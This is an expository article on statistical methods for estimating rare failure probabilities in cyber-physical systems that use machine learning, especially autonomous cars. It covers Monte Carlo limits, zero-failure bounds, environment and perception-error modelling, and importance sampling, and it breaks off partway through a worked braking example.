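# Estimating Rare Failure Probabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems That Use Machine Learning

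## Why rare failures are hard to measure

Rare-event estimation is a set of statistical methods for measuring the probability of events that almost never happen. Engineers apply it to cars, aircraft, power grids and medical devices, where one failure can kill and a mature design fails so rarely that ordinary testing may never produce an example. The methods simulate the system many times, steer the runs towards failure, and then correct the failure count for this steering to estimate the probability of failure in normal operation.

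### Cyber-physical systems and the limits of proof

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers as examples. An electricity grid or an insulin pump also fits the definition.

Machine learning can handle perception, prediction or control in a cyber-physical system. A perception network turns camera images or radar returns into an estimate of the surroundings, such as the distance to the car ahead. A prediction model fitted to past data forecasts other drivers' behavior, electricity demand or a patient's blood sugar. A learned control policy chooses an action, such as how hard to brake or how much insulin to give. These parts form a loop because each action changes what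 the sensors detect next, so a small error early in a run can grow.

The example used throughout is a car whose braking system relies on a learned distance estimator. Each time the car approaches an obstacle, the estimator makes an error X, measured in standard deviations, which follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The car crashes when X is at least 5. Real cars are more complicated, but in this example a table of the normal distribution gives the failure probability p, 2.87 in ten million, so any method's estimate can be checked against it.

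The best assurance of safety would be a proof. In formal verification, an engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and analyzes whether any disturbance can make it fail. A disturbance is any random influence on a run, such as sensor noise or another driver's action. When the analysis succeeds, it either finds a failing case or proves that none exists.

Formal proof rarely works on a whole car, because it has to cover every possible execution and there are far too many. A common kind of artificial neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through, so a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of neuron states. In the worst case, a proof has to deal with an enormous number of them. Researchers have verified properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large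 for these techniques.

The system's surroundings also make rare failures hard to measure. A requirement such as "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" involves both the car and pedestrians, so the mathematical model has to include human behavior, which no one can describe with exact equations. Failures also unfold over time, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. If ten different things could happen in each second of a drive, one minute of driving would have 10⁶⁰ possible histories.

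Most work on large systems therefore treats the system as a black box, which means that engineers run it and observe its behavior without using its internal workings. An article by the Stanford AI Lab describes this as giving up formal guarantees in order to handle larger systems. Engineers may find a failure by running the system, but no finite number of runs can prove that none exists, so they estimate how often the system will fail instead of trying to establish whether it can.

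### Finding a failure and measuring its probability

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in black-box testing that people outside the field easily confuse. Here x denotes the whole sequence of disturbances in one run. The base distribution, the probability model of the conditions the system meets in normal operation, gives each x a probability density P₀(x).

- **Falsification** is the search for any x that makes the system fail, however improbable that x may be.
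- **Most-likely failure analysis** is the search for the failing x with the highest density P₀(x).
- **Failure probability estimation** is the calculation of p, the total probability under P₀ of all the x that make the system fail.

Falsification, which searches for failing runs, suits debugging because an engineer can study such a run and repair the fault without knowing its probability. The search usually follows a safety measure, a number computed from each run that falls as the run becomes more dangerous, such as the closest distance between two vehicles. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a search algorithm tested an adaptive cruise control system and found failures that depended on complicated manoeuvres by the car in front. Ordinary random sampling would seldom have found them.

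Whoever decides whether to let the car on the road needs the probability of failure, which neither kind of search provides. Suppose a second car has the same estimator as the example car, plus a backup radar that takes over whenever the error exceeds 5.01. The second car crashes only when X lies between 5 and 5.01. Falsification succeeds on both cars and could return the same failing run for each. The most likely failure is also the same for both, at X = 5, with the same density. Yet the first car crashes in 2.87 of every ten million encounters and the second in about 0.145, roughly one-twentieth as often. A limit of one crash per ten million encounters would rule out the first car and allow the second, but a regulator could not tell the cars apart from the results of the two searches.

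The probability of failure depends on how large the set of failing runs is, as well as on how likely the most likely one is. The most likely failure is a single point in that set, but calculating the probability requires integrating the probability density over the whole set. For a black-box system, nobody knows the set's shape in advance.

### The cost of counting

The obvious way to estimate p is crude Monte Carlo, which draws N independent runs from the base distribution and reports the share that fail. It needs no knowledge of the system's internals, and its estimates equal p on average. Its weakness is that individual estimates scatter around p.

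To see how large the scatter is, score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean p and variance p(1−p). The estimate is the average of N independent scores, so its variance is p(1−p)/N and its standard error is the square root of that. An error of one in a million means little until one knows whether p itself is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so the useful quantity is the relative error, the standard error divided by p:

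relative error = √((1−p) / (Np))

When p is small, 1−p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures in N runs. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and 1% requires about 10,000. Safe runs add almost nothing to precision, however many there are. The formula doesn't include the number of disturbances in a run, so crude Monte Carlo works as well for complicated systems as for simple ones, provided they fail often enough.

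The braking system doesn't. With p at 2.87 in ten million, 100 failures take about 350 million runs.

| Runs (N) | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.29 | 187% | 75% |
| 10 million | 2.9 | 59% | 6% |
| 350 million | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| 35 billion | 10,000 | 1% | practically zero |

The row for one million runs shows that even a test this large cannot produce an estimate close to the true crash probability. Three times out of four, the tester sees no crash and reports an estimate of zero. The rest of the time, the tester sees at least one crash and reports at least one in a million, which is more than three times the true value.

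If a realistic simulation of one encounter took ten seconds, running 350 million of them would take one processor about 110 years, or a thousand processors about 40 days. Engineers would have to rerun them all after every change to the software.

### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures still gives some information about the failure probability p. The chance that N independent runs all pass is (1−p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when N·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) ≈ −p, so the chance of seeing no failures is about 5% when p ≈ 3/N.

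If a system completes N runs without a failure, 3/N is an upper bound on its failure probability p at 95% confidence, because any larger p would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. A million clean runs of the braking system would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that p is below three in a million. This bound is correct, but it is about ten times the actual value of p.

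The 3/N bound holds only for runs drawn from the base distribution. It doesn't apply when a falsification algorithm searches for failures and finds none, because the algorithm's N runs are not a random sample of normal operation. The Stanford AI Lab lists how much confidence an unsuccessful search justifies as an open question, one that calls for algorithms with formal or probabilistic guarantees.

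*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure bound to test driving. It treated each mile as one trial and calculated how many miles without a death would show that autonomous cars kill no more often than human drivers do. American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly three trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, and about 420 million at 99%. More common events require far fewer miles. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

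Kalra and Paddock present 275 million miles as a lower bound, which is optimistic because it assumes the fleet covers that distance without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a one in four chance of causing at least one.

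*Driving to Safety* also calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate rather than only bound it. Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. The crude Monte Carlo formula applies here too. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a 20% margin corresponds to a relative error of about 10%, which requires roughly 100 failures, whether on the road or in a simulator.

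When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car. By late October 2026, it had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Other American fleets are much smaller. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla claimed its first 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, but Kothari, who wrote it, could not establish whether that figure includes supervised driving.

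Waymo has now driven more than the 275 million miles that once looked out of reach, but this does not establish its death rate. The bound requires a record free of the event in question, and Waymo's record includes serious crashes. The company reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, a category that includes deaths and counts crashes regardless of fault. That is about three crashes in 271 million miles. By the square-root rule, a rate based on three events has a relative error of nearly 60%. The rate for crashes with any reported injury is based on about 180 events and has a relative error of about 7%.

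Three serious crashes are still enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that federal regulators require and publish. The comparison is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but the actual rate of the worst outcomes is still poorly measured.

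The formulas assume that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions, and more driving does not make that assumption true. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how insurers should price robotaxis, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk and each new city as a change in conditions. The 300 million miles combine many software versions in several cities, and the version on the road today has driven only some of them. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark has a similar problem, because the national death rate includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and motorways, while Waymo's own human benchmarks exclude motorways.

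Waymo's fleet is also far from reaching 8.8 billion miles. Jang cites a total of 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so the fleet added about 100 million miles in the following six months. At that pace, driving the remaining miles would take more than forty years. The fleet is growing and could well get there sooner, but it is very unlikely to run the same software throughout.

### Where the methods came from

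Simulation removes some of these obstacles, because engineers can hold the software fixed and nobody gets hurt. But crude Monte Carlo still needs just as many runs. Rare-event methods are designed to reduce that number. Importance sampling, for instance, draws runs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each run to correct for the change.

Physicists first faced this problem when simulating particles passing through thick shields. Very few particles get through, so a simulation that follows each one from the start uses nearly all its computing time on particles that the shield absorbs. In 1951, Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published a sampling method for particle transmission, drawing on an unpublished report by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Telecommunications engineers had the same difficulty with networks that lose data only when a queue overflows.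 In the early 1990s, Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano developed RESTART, which copies a simulation whenever it gets closer to the rare event and continues the copies from that point.

In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation to help structural engineers estimate the probability that a building or bridge would fail under random loads such as earthquakes. Their problem is the closest of these to the braking example because the structure fails when some combination of random inputs crosses a limit, and checking each combination requires running a computationally demanding model.

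## Defining the failure and modelling the operating environment

Every rare-event method, crude Monte Carlo included, estimates the same quantity:

p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

X stands for everything random in one run and is drawn from the base distribution P₀. The safety measure f assigns the run a single number, and the run fails when that number is at or below the failure threshold γ.

In the braking example, a natural safety measure is f(X) = 5 − X, the number of standard deviations left before a crash, with threshold γ = 0.

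Engineers have to settle all four parts before sampling, and no sampling method can correct a bad choice. If P₀ is wrong, extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure probability.

### What goes into X

The simplest X contains only the starting conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which another car cuts into the autonomous car's lane. The paper assumes that the other driver holds a constant speed and does not react once the manoeuvre begins. The gap and relative speed at that moment therefore determine the whole run, so an engineer can plot each X as a point on a two-dimensional graph and see where the crashes lie. This makes the model less realistic, since a real driver might brake halfway through or give up the manoeuvre.

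The alternative is to draw a new disturbance at every step. In a second test that Liu and colleagues propose, the surrounding cars choose fresh actions throughout the drive, so X contains the starting state s₀ and every later set of actions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. Its probability is a product:

P₀(X) = P(s₀) × P(u₀ | s₀) × P(u₁ | s₁) × …

Each factor is the probability of the actions at one step, given the traffic at that step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives a more general version, in which the disturbance at each step can alter the sensor readings, the system's choice of action or the way the surroundings change. The number of dimensions grows quickly. With three disturbances at each of 100 steps, X is a list of 300 numbers, which is too many dimensions to map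 by eye.

The simulation treats everything outside X as deterministic. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) simulates a car that follows another until the one in front stops abruptly. The only random element is whether the following car's obstacle detector detects the car ahead at each step. The braking and physics follow fixed rules given the detector's output. Therefore, p includes crashes caused by missed detections but not those caused by worn brakes or icy roads.

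### Turning a run into a number

For collisions, the usual safety measures are the smallest distance between two vehicles and the smallest time to collision during the run. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or how long the vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed.

More complicated requirements call for a formal language. Signal temporal logic is a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, and it comes with rules for scoring how comfortably a run satisfies a statement. Engineers call this score the robustness. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, so γ is normally 0. The main rules are short:

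- "The distance is at least 2 metres" scores the distance minus 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over a period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Innes and Ramamoorthy required the two cars to stay at least 2 metres apart. A run scores 1.5 if the cars' closest approach is 3.5 metres, and −0.8 if it is 1.2 metres.

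Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. With horizontal separation h and vertical separation v, the rules give the score

f = lowest value over the flight of max(h − 500, v − 100)

The maximum appears because the aircraft are safe as long as either separation is large enough.

This formula is correct, but it can mislead a search. Suppose the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically at their closest. The score is the larger of 2,500 and 300, so it is 2,500. If a disturbance then reduces the vertical separation to 50 feet, well inside the limit, the score is still 2,500. A search that keeps only changes that lower the score would discard this one, even though only the horizontal separation still has to shrink. Corso and colleagues identify this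 as a general weakness of robustness scores, because variables with large values tend to dominate them. Rescaling the variables helps only if the engineer knows their ranges in advance. Corso and colleagues also describe another remedy, which is to score each variable separately and use an algorithm to choose which score to lower next.

Minimum distance has a different flaw in that it ignores closing speed. It rates a car standing 1.5 metres behind another in a traffic jam as closer to a collision than a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour that is 30 metres, or about one second, from a stationary truck. A search guided by minimum distance could use up its runs on traffic jams. Time to collision ranks the two cases correctly because the closing speed in the jam is zero.

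Two safety measures that put the same runs at or below their thresholds define the same failure, so they give the same p. In the braking example, f could be 1 for a safe run and 0 for a crash, and p would still be 2.87 in ten million. Crude Monte Carlo would work just as well, but a method that steers runs towards failure would get no guidance from f, because an error of 4.9 would score the same as an error of zero. With a limited number of runs, such a method may miss some or all of the failures and give an estimate of p that is far too low.

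The threshold strongly affects p. If engineers in the braking example set γ at 0.5 instead of 0, they count every error of at least 4.5 as a failure. The probability rises about 12-fold, to 3.4 in a million, and covers near misses as well as crashes. The right threshold is not always obvious. Innes and Ramamoorthy measured their 2-metre limit from the camera behind the windscreen to the rear of the other car, so much of that distance is the car's own bonnet, and the limit is closer to a crash than it sounds.

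### Fitting the base distribution

P₀ usually comes from recorded data, expert judgement or both. For traffic, the simplest method is to count what drivers do. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used recordings of ordinary highway driving in daylight on dry roads. They sorted the drivers' behavior into 33 actions, consisting of a left or right lane change and 31 levels of acceleration. For each traffic situation, they set the probability of an action to the share of drivers who took it, and the simulated cars drew a new action from these probabilities every second.

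Counting works well for common behavior, and the simulated speeds and gaps closely matched the recorded ones, but it works less well for anything unusual. The recordings held 186 million data points but only about 14,000 lane changes, which Feng and colleagues had to divide among many combinations of speed and distance. They also assumed that all drivers choose independently and that every lane change finishes within one step, so the model cannot include a driver who begins to change lanes, notices another car and swerves back.

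In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) replaced the counting with a neural network. They recorded traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and trained the network to predict a probability distribution for each vehicle's next movement from the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement. The simulation draws from that distribution, moves the vehicles, and repeats. Because the network processes all the vehicles together, it can represent drivers who react to one another.

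Nearly all the training data showed normal driving, so the network predicted dangerous moments poorly and its simulated drivers crashed far too often. Yan and colleagues corrected this with a filter. Whenever the next predicted step contains a crash, the filter lets the crash happen with a certain acceptance probability. Otherwise a second network moves the vehicles apart. To set the acceptance probability, they ran the simulation, compared its crash rate with the real one and rescaled:

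new acceptance probability = old acceptance probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If the simulation produced four times too many crashes, the researchers would cut the acceptance probability to a quarter of its value and run the simulation again. They then set a separate acceptance probability for each type of crash, so that the mix of crash types would match police reports from 2016 to 2020.

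Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the finished model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues had adjusted the acceptance probabilities until the rates matched, so the match is not an independent test of the model. The simulated figures for crash severity, the distances between vehicles in near misses and the times by which vehicles missed each other also resembled the real ones. These comparisons are more persuasive because none of them was a direct target of the tuning.

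That is good evidence for one roundabout. Its crash rate per mile is roughly 200 times the American average that Yan and colleagues cite, which is why there was a crash record to tune the model against. Most roads have no such record. The model also describes how people drive around other human drivers, and Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around an autonomous car.

Liu and colleagues start instead from the causes of crashes. At each step, every simulated driver has a small probability of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjust the probabilities of the different human errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches crash statistics. This has an advantage over the filter because the simulated crashes have causes that also operate on real roads. The method assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the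 number of crashes it causes. They accept that this holds only for small changes, so they limit each adjustment and repeat the process.

Other work fits P₀ differently. A 2018 highway study used simulated drivers trained to imitate recorded ones, insulin pump studies use models of meals and patients, and many power grid studies treat fluctuations in supply and demand as Gaussian.

### Modelling the errors of a perception network

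When a car perceives traffic through a neural network, a model of its operating environment needs to include perception errors as well as traffic. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that a simulated car with perfect information about its surroundings finished all 54 test scenarios safely. When a learned perception module replaced that information, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in 45 of the same scenarios.

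The direct way to include these errors is to render an image for every moment of every run and feed it to the network. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that this takes an order of magnitude more computation. They also doubt that the results are very meaningful, because rendered images still look so unlike photographs that a network may make different mistakes on them.

A perception error model skips the images. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as a function that takes the true surroundings and returns the surroundings as the car would perceive them:

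perceived world = true world + error

A perception error can be a missed object, a detected object that isn't there, a wrong label, or a wrong position or size. The simulator draws an error at each step, applies it to the true positions and passes the result to the driving software. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) lists engineering knowledge, real data and simulated data as three possible bases for a model of these errors.

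Innes and Ramamoorthy ran a widely used object detector on real street photographs from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it found. They then trained a small network to predict the probability of a detection from 14 numbers that describe the obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. On obstacles held back from training, the network scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the 14 numbers explain some of the misses but far from all. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that time of day, weather and reflections from the road also matter, and KITTI's labels do not cover these.

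The timing of errors matters even more than their number. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that losing a vehicle for brief moments is less dangerous than losing it for a single long stretch. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the effect of timing with a detector that finds an obstacle in 99% of images, processes 20 images a second, and must miss the obstacle for a full second to cause a crash. If each miss is independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰.

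Suppose instead that half of the misses come from one obstacle in 200 that the detector never recognises, perhaps a trailer of an unusual shape. The detector still finds obstacles in about 99% of images. But the probability of missing one for a full second is now about one in 200, which makes the crash probability more than 37 orders of magnitude higher than in the previous case.

The model that Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted lies between these extremes. The chance of a miss depends on the obstacle and its distance, but given these, misses in successive images are independent. Using this model, they estimate a crash probability of about 5 in 10¹⁵ for their braking scenario. An estimate that small is hard to trust, because low sun on a wet road could hide a vehicle for a second or more, and the model cannot represent this.

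In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) model position errors with a Gaussian process, which lets the average error vary with the situation. They reject the common assumption that errors follow the same Gaussian distribution everywhere, because a laser sensor may be accurate at close range but very inaccurate for distant or partly hidden vehicles. The Gaussian process also specifies how strongly errors in similar situations are correlated, so it can represent a run of related mistakes.

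Some error models, including the one that Innes and Ramamoorthy built in 2022, cannot produce phantom objects because they start from objects that really exist. This omission matters because phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision in simulations by Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with one of six kinds of perception error. Missed objects, blind regions, delays and errors in angle also significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth kind, a drift in the perceived position along a straight line, brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase collisions.

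### From scenarios to miles

Most simulations give a probability per scenario, while regulators and insurers think in miles. The conversion is a multiplication:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × p

If a car meets a scenario once per 1,000 miles and fails in it once in 100,000 times, it fails once per 100 million miles. That is close to the rate of deaths on American roads, so a failure probability of one in 100,000 is much less safe than it sounds. If the car in the braking example approaches an obstacle once every ten miles, its p of 2.87 in ten million means a crash about every 35 million miles.

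For a whole vehicle, engineers add up the products for all its scenarios. The total covers only the scenarios on their list, and any error in an encounter rate makes the total wrong too. The encounter rate also depends on the car. Liu and colleagues observe that a car which avoids other drivers' blind spots will have fewer vehicles cut in front of it. Two cars could therefore handle cut-ins equally well and still have different crash rates, because one encounters them more often. This dependence on the car is the main argument for simulating continuous traffic, as Yan and colleagues do, which gives a rate per kilometre directly.

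### The thin tails

The most serious objection to all these estimates is that p depends on the extreme tail of P₀, where data are scarcest. The braking example shows how sensitive the result can be to that tail.

| Assumption | Crash probability p | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal error, crash at 5 | 2.87 in ten million | 1 |
| Standard deviation 1% larger | 3.7 in ten million | 1.3 times |
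| Standard deviation 10% larger | 2.7 in a million | 9.5 times |
| Standard deviation 10% smaller | 1.4 in a hundred million | one-twentieth |
| Standard deviation three times larger in one encounter per 1,000 | 4.8 in 100,000 | 170 times |
| Standard normal error, crash at 4.8 | 7.9 in ten million | 2.8 times |

A sample of 200 measured errors gives the standard deviation to within about 10% at 95% confidence. The upper end of the resulting range for p is about 200 times the lower end, even though 10% would be precise enough for most purposes. Taking 20,000 measurements would reduce the uncertainty in the standard deviation to about 1% and narrow the range for p.

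The fifth row is more worrying because the shape of the distribution changes as well as its width. If glare affects one encounter in every thousand and makes the errors three times as large, glare would cause more than 99% of the crashes but raise the overall standard deviation by only 0.4%, which would not look unusual. In 2,000 measured encounters, engineers would expect about two with glare, and there is about a 90% chance that they would see no error large enough to cause a crash.

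Real driving models have the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues report that their second network, which moves vehicles apart, reduced the error in the simulated crash rate by several orders of magnitude. Without it, the model reproduced ordinary traffic well but was still very wrong about crashes. Errors can also make the car appear safer than it is. If simulated drivers leave slightly more space between vehicles than real drivers do, the simulation will show too few crashes.

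Crash records fill only part of the gap. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, describe them as sparse, spread unevenly over crash types and kept in formats that are hard to combine, from police reports to video. They also tested two existing programs that generate crash scenarios. Real drivers mostly brake in the last seconds before a collision, whereas the simulated drivers in both programs tended to keep accelerating. The programs were designed to produce collisions, not to estimate a probability, and anyone who built P₀ from their crashes would be testing the car against driver behaviour that is rare in real crashes.

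### Errors in the simulator

Even a perfect P₀ gives a wrong estimate of p if the simulator computes the wrong outcome. In the last row of the table, the simulated brakes are slightly too good, so the real car crashes at an error of 4.8 and the simulated car at 5. The true crash probability is nearly three times the estimate.

More runs do not reduce this kind of error. The relative error formula for crude Monte Carlo covers only random sampling error, as do the error bars on any other sampling method. A published estimate "within 10%" is within 10% of the value that the simulator and P₀ would give after infinitely many runs. It could be much further from the real failure probability, and the difference cannot be detected from the simulation.

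Simulators model some parts of the driving environment better than others. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider the physics of modern driving simulators highly accurate but the simulated sensor data poor. Yan and colleagues find that developers have put most of their effort into modelling the vehicle and much less into modelling the behavior of other drivers. The largest errors are therefore probably in the sensor data and the behavior of other drivers, which are also the parts that matter most for a learned system.

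### How far the replies go

Engineers can define a set of plausible distributions, rather than rely on a single P₀, and report the highest p that any of them gives. In the braking example, if the standard deviation could be anywhere within 10% of its estimated value, the worst case is 2.7 in a million. A safety limit is harder to meet with this worst-case value than with the estimate from P₀ alone.

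Its value depends on the set. A set that contains only normal distributions leaves out the glare. A set that contains every distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 includes some under which the car crashes in 3.8% of encounters (Cantelli's inequality), and no car could pass a limit on that basis. Allowing only distributions close to P₀ doesn't help much. If engineers can establish only that P₀ puts no more than 0.1% of its probability in the wrong place, all of that 0.1% might belong to crashes, and the worst case is just over one in a thousand. To bring it down to one in a million, they would need to know the distribution to within one part in a million. Without further assumptions about the distribution's shape, that takes about as much data as counting the crashes directly.

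Sensitivity analysis is a more modest method, in which engineers change one assumption at a time and see how far p moves. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) applies it to perception failures at intersections, comparing a car whose perception can fail in any braking state with cars whose perception can fail in only one. The order of the results was as expected, but the model also showed the size of the differences. In the braking example, a 10% error in the encounter rate changes the crash rate by 10%, while a 10% error in the standard deviation of the estimator's errors changes it almost tenfold. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on measuring the estimator's errors. However, sensitivity analysis cannot show which value is true, and it covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary.

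Of these replies, only correction with real-world data adds new information. It works reasonably well for human drivers because there are decades of crash records, which Yan et al. and Liu et al. both use. A new autonomous car has no such history, but engineers can compare its simulated and real near misses instead, since near misses are common enough to count.

In the braking example, the original model predicts about 14 errors of at least 3 in 10,000 real encounters. If the standard deviation is actually 10% larger, there will be about 32, and engineers comparing the counts will notice. If the problem is glare in one encounter per thousand, there will be about 15, and they almost certainly won't notice the difference. Near misses reveal that a distribution is too narrow, but they can easily fail to reveal a rare separate cause. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* gives a real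 example of this. Its method uses a data-based model of perception errors to correct the car's perception as it drives, and it made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the network made errors that fell outside the model.

Comparisons between two systems are less sensitive to errors in P₀ than absolute failure probabilities are. When the systems fail in similar circumstances, a mistaken P₀ tends to distort both estimates in the same direction. Under the original distribution, the second car, with its backup radar, crashes about one-twentieth as often as the first. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, both crash probabilities rise by roughly a factor of ten, but the ratio between them changes only to about one twenty-fourth. An engineer can therefore be more confident that a software update made the car safer than that its crash probability is below one in a million.

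### Deliberate attacks

All of this assumes that X is random, which is false when an attacker chooses X. Nascimento and colleagues mention several published attacks on perception, including false laser signals that make a car detect objects that aren't there and physical objects designed to deceive cameras and laser sensors at once. If an attacker can push the distance estimator's error above 5, the car in the braking example crashes every time the attacker tries, even though errors that large occur naturally only 2.87 times in ten million.

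Attacks are hard to include in P₀ because their frequency depends on who wants to cause harm, what equipment costs and which weaknesses are public, and it can change suddenly. Unlike weather and ordinary drivers, attackers also adapt to the system. If engineers close one weakness, attackers move to another, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

Falsification is more suitable for attacks, because what matters is whether an attacker could cause a failing run and at what cost. A failing run that would occur naturally once in a trillion encounters adds almost nothing to p, so an engineer who cares only about p could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who can reproduce it with cheap equipment can use it as well as any other failure, and the same attack may work on every car that runs the same software.

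## Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling avoids most of the 350 million runs that crude Monte Carlo needs for the braking example by drawing from a proposal distribution Q that makes failures common. A plain count of those failures would put p far too high, so each failing run counts according to its likelihood ratio, or weight:

w(x) = P₀(x) / Q(x)

If Q makes some run a thousand times more likely than it is in normal operation, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. Safe runs score zero, and the estimate is the average score:

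p̂ = (1/N) × (sum of w(Xᵢ) over the runs that fail)

### Why the weights give the right answer

The expected score of a run drawn from Q is an integral over all the failing x. Each x contributes its weight times the density with which Q produces it, and Q cancels:

∫ [P₀(x) / Q(x)] × Q(x) dx = ∫ P₀(x) dx = p

The estimator is therefore unbiased, provided that Q is positive wherever a failing run has positive density under P₀ (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). A proposal can exclude safe runs entirely, but if it excludes some failures, the expected estimate falls below p by the probability of those failures under P₀. In the braking example, a proposal that produced only errors between 5 and 5.5 would underestimate p by 6.6% on average, however many runs the engineer simulated.

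The weights do not depend on the inner workings of the car, so the method suits black boxes. Computing them does require the value of P₀(x), so a traffic simulator that produces realistic drivers but cannot give the probability of what they did is not enough.

Sometimes P₀ is known only up to a constant factor. Dividing by the sum of all the weights instead of by N cancels the factor, but Owen shows that this limits how small the error can be. For a rare failure, the relative error is at least about 2/√N even with the best possible proposal, so an error of 10% requires at least about 400 runs.

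Ordinary importance sampling has no such floor. Suppose Q were the failure distribution, which is P₀ restricted to failing runs and rescaled:

Q*(x) = P₀(x) / p if x fails, and 0 otherwise

If the engineer sampled from the failure distribution Q*, every run would fail and every weight would equal P₀(x) / Q*(x) = p, so a single run would give p exactly. But the formula for Q* contains p, the number the engineer is trying to find. Q* is still useful as a target, because a proposal that resembles it gives nearly equal weights and therefore a small error.

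### The braking example with 570 runs

Take a normal proposal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so that half of all runs crash. The likelihood ratio is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x−5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x)

A run with an error of exactly 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a crash, and a run with an error of 6 counts as 0.025 millionths.

The precision depends on the variance of one run's score, which is the mean of the squared score minus p². One factor of w cancels against Q, as before, and the mean square becomes

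∫ w(x)² Q(x) dx = ∫ w(x) P₀(x) dx = e²⁵ × P(Z ≥ 10)

with both integrals running from 5 upwards and Z standard normal. The last step holds because exp(12.5 − 5x) times the standard normal density equals e²⁵ times a normal density centred at −5, and the crash threshold lies ten standard deviations above −5. The numbers are:

- e²⁵ = 7.20 × 10¹⁰ and P(Z ≥ 10) = 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴, so the mean square is 5.49 × 10⁻¹³.
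- p² = (2.87 × 10⁻⁷)² = 8.22 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the mean square is 6.68 p².
- The variance of one score is 6.68 p² − p² = 5.68 p².

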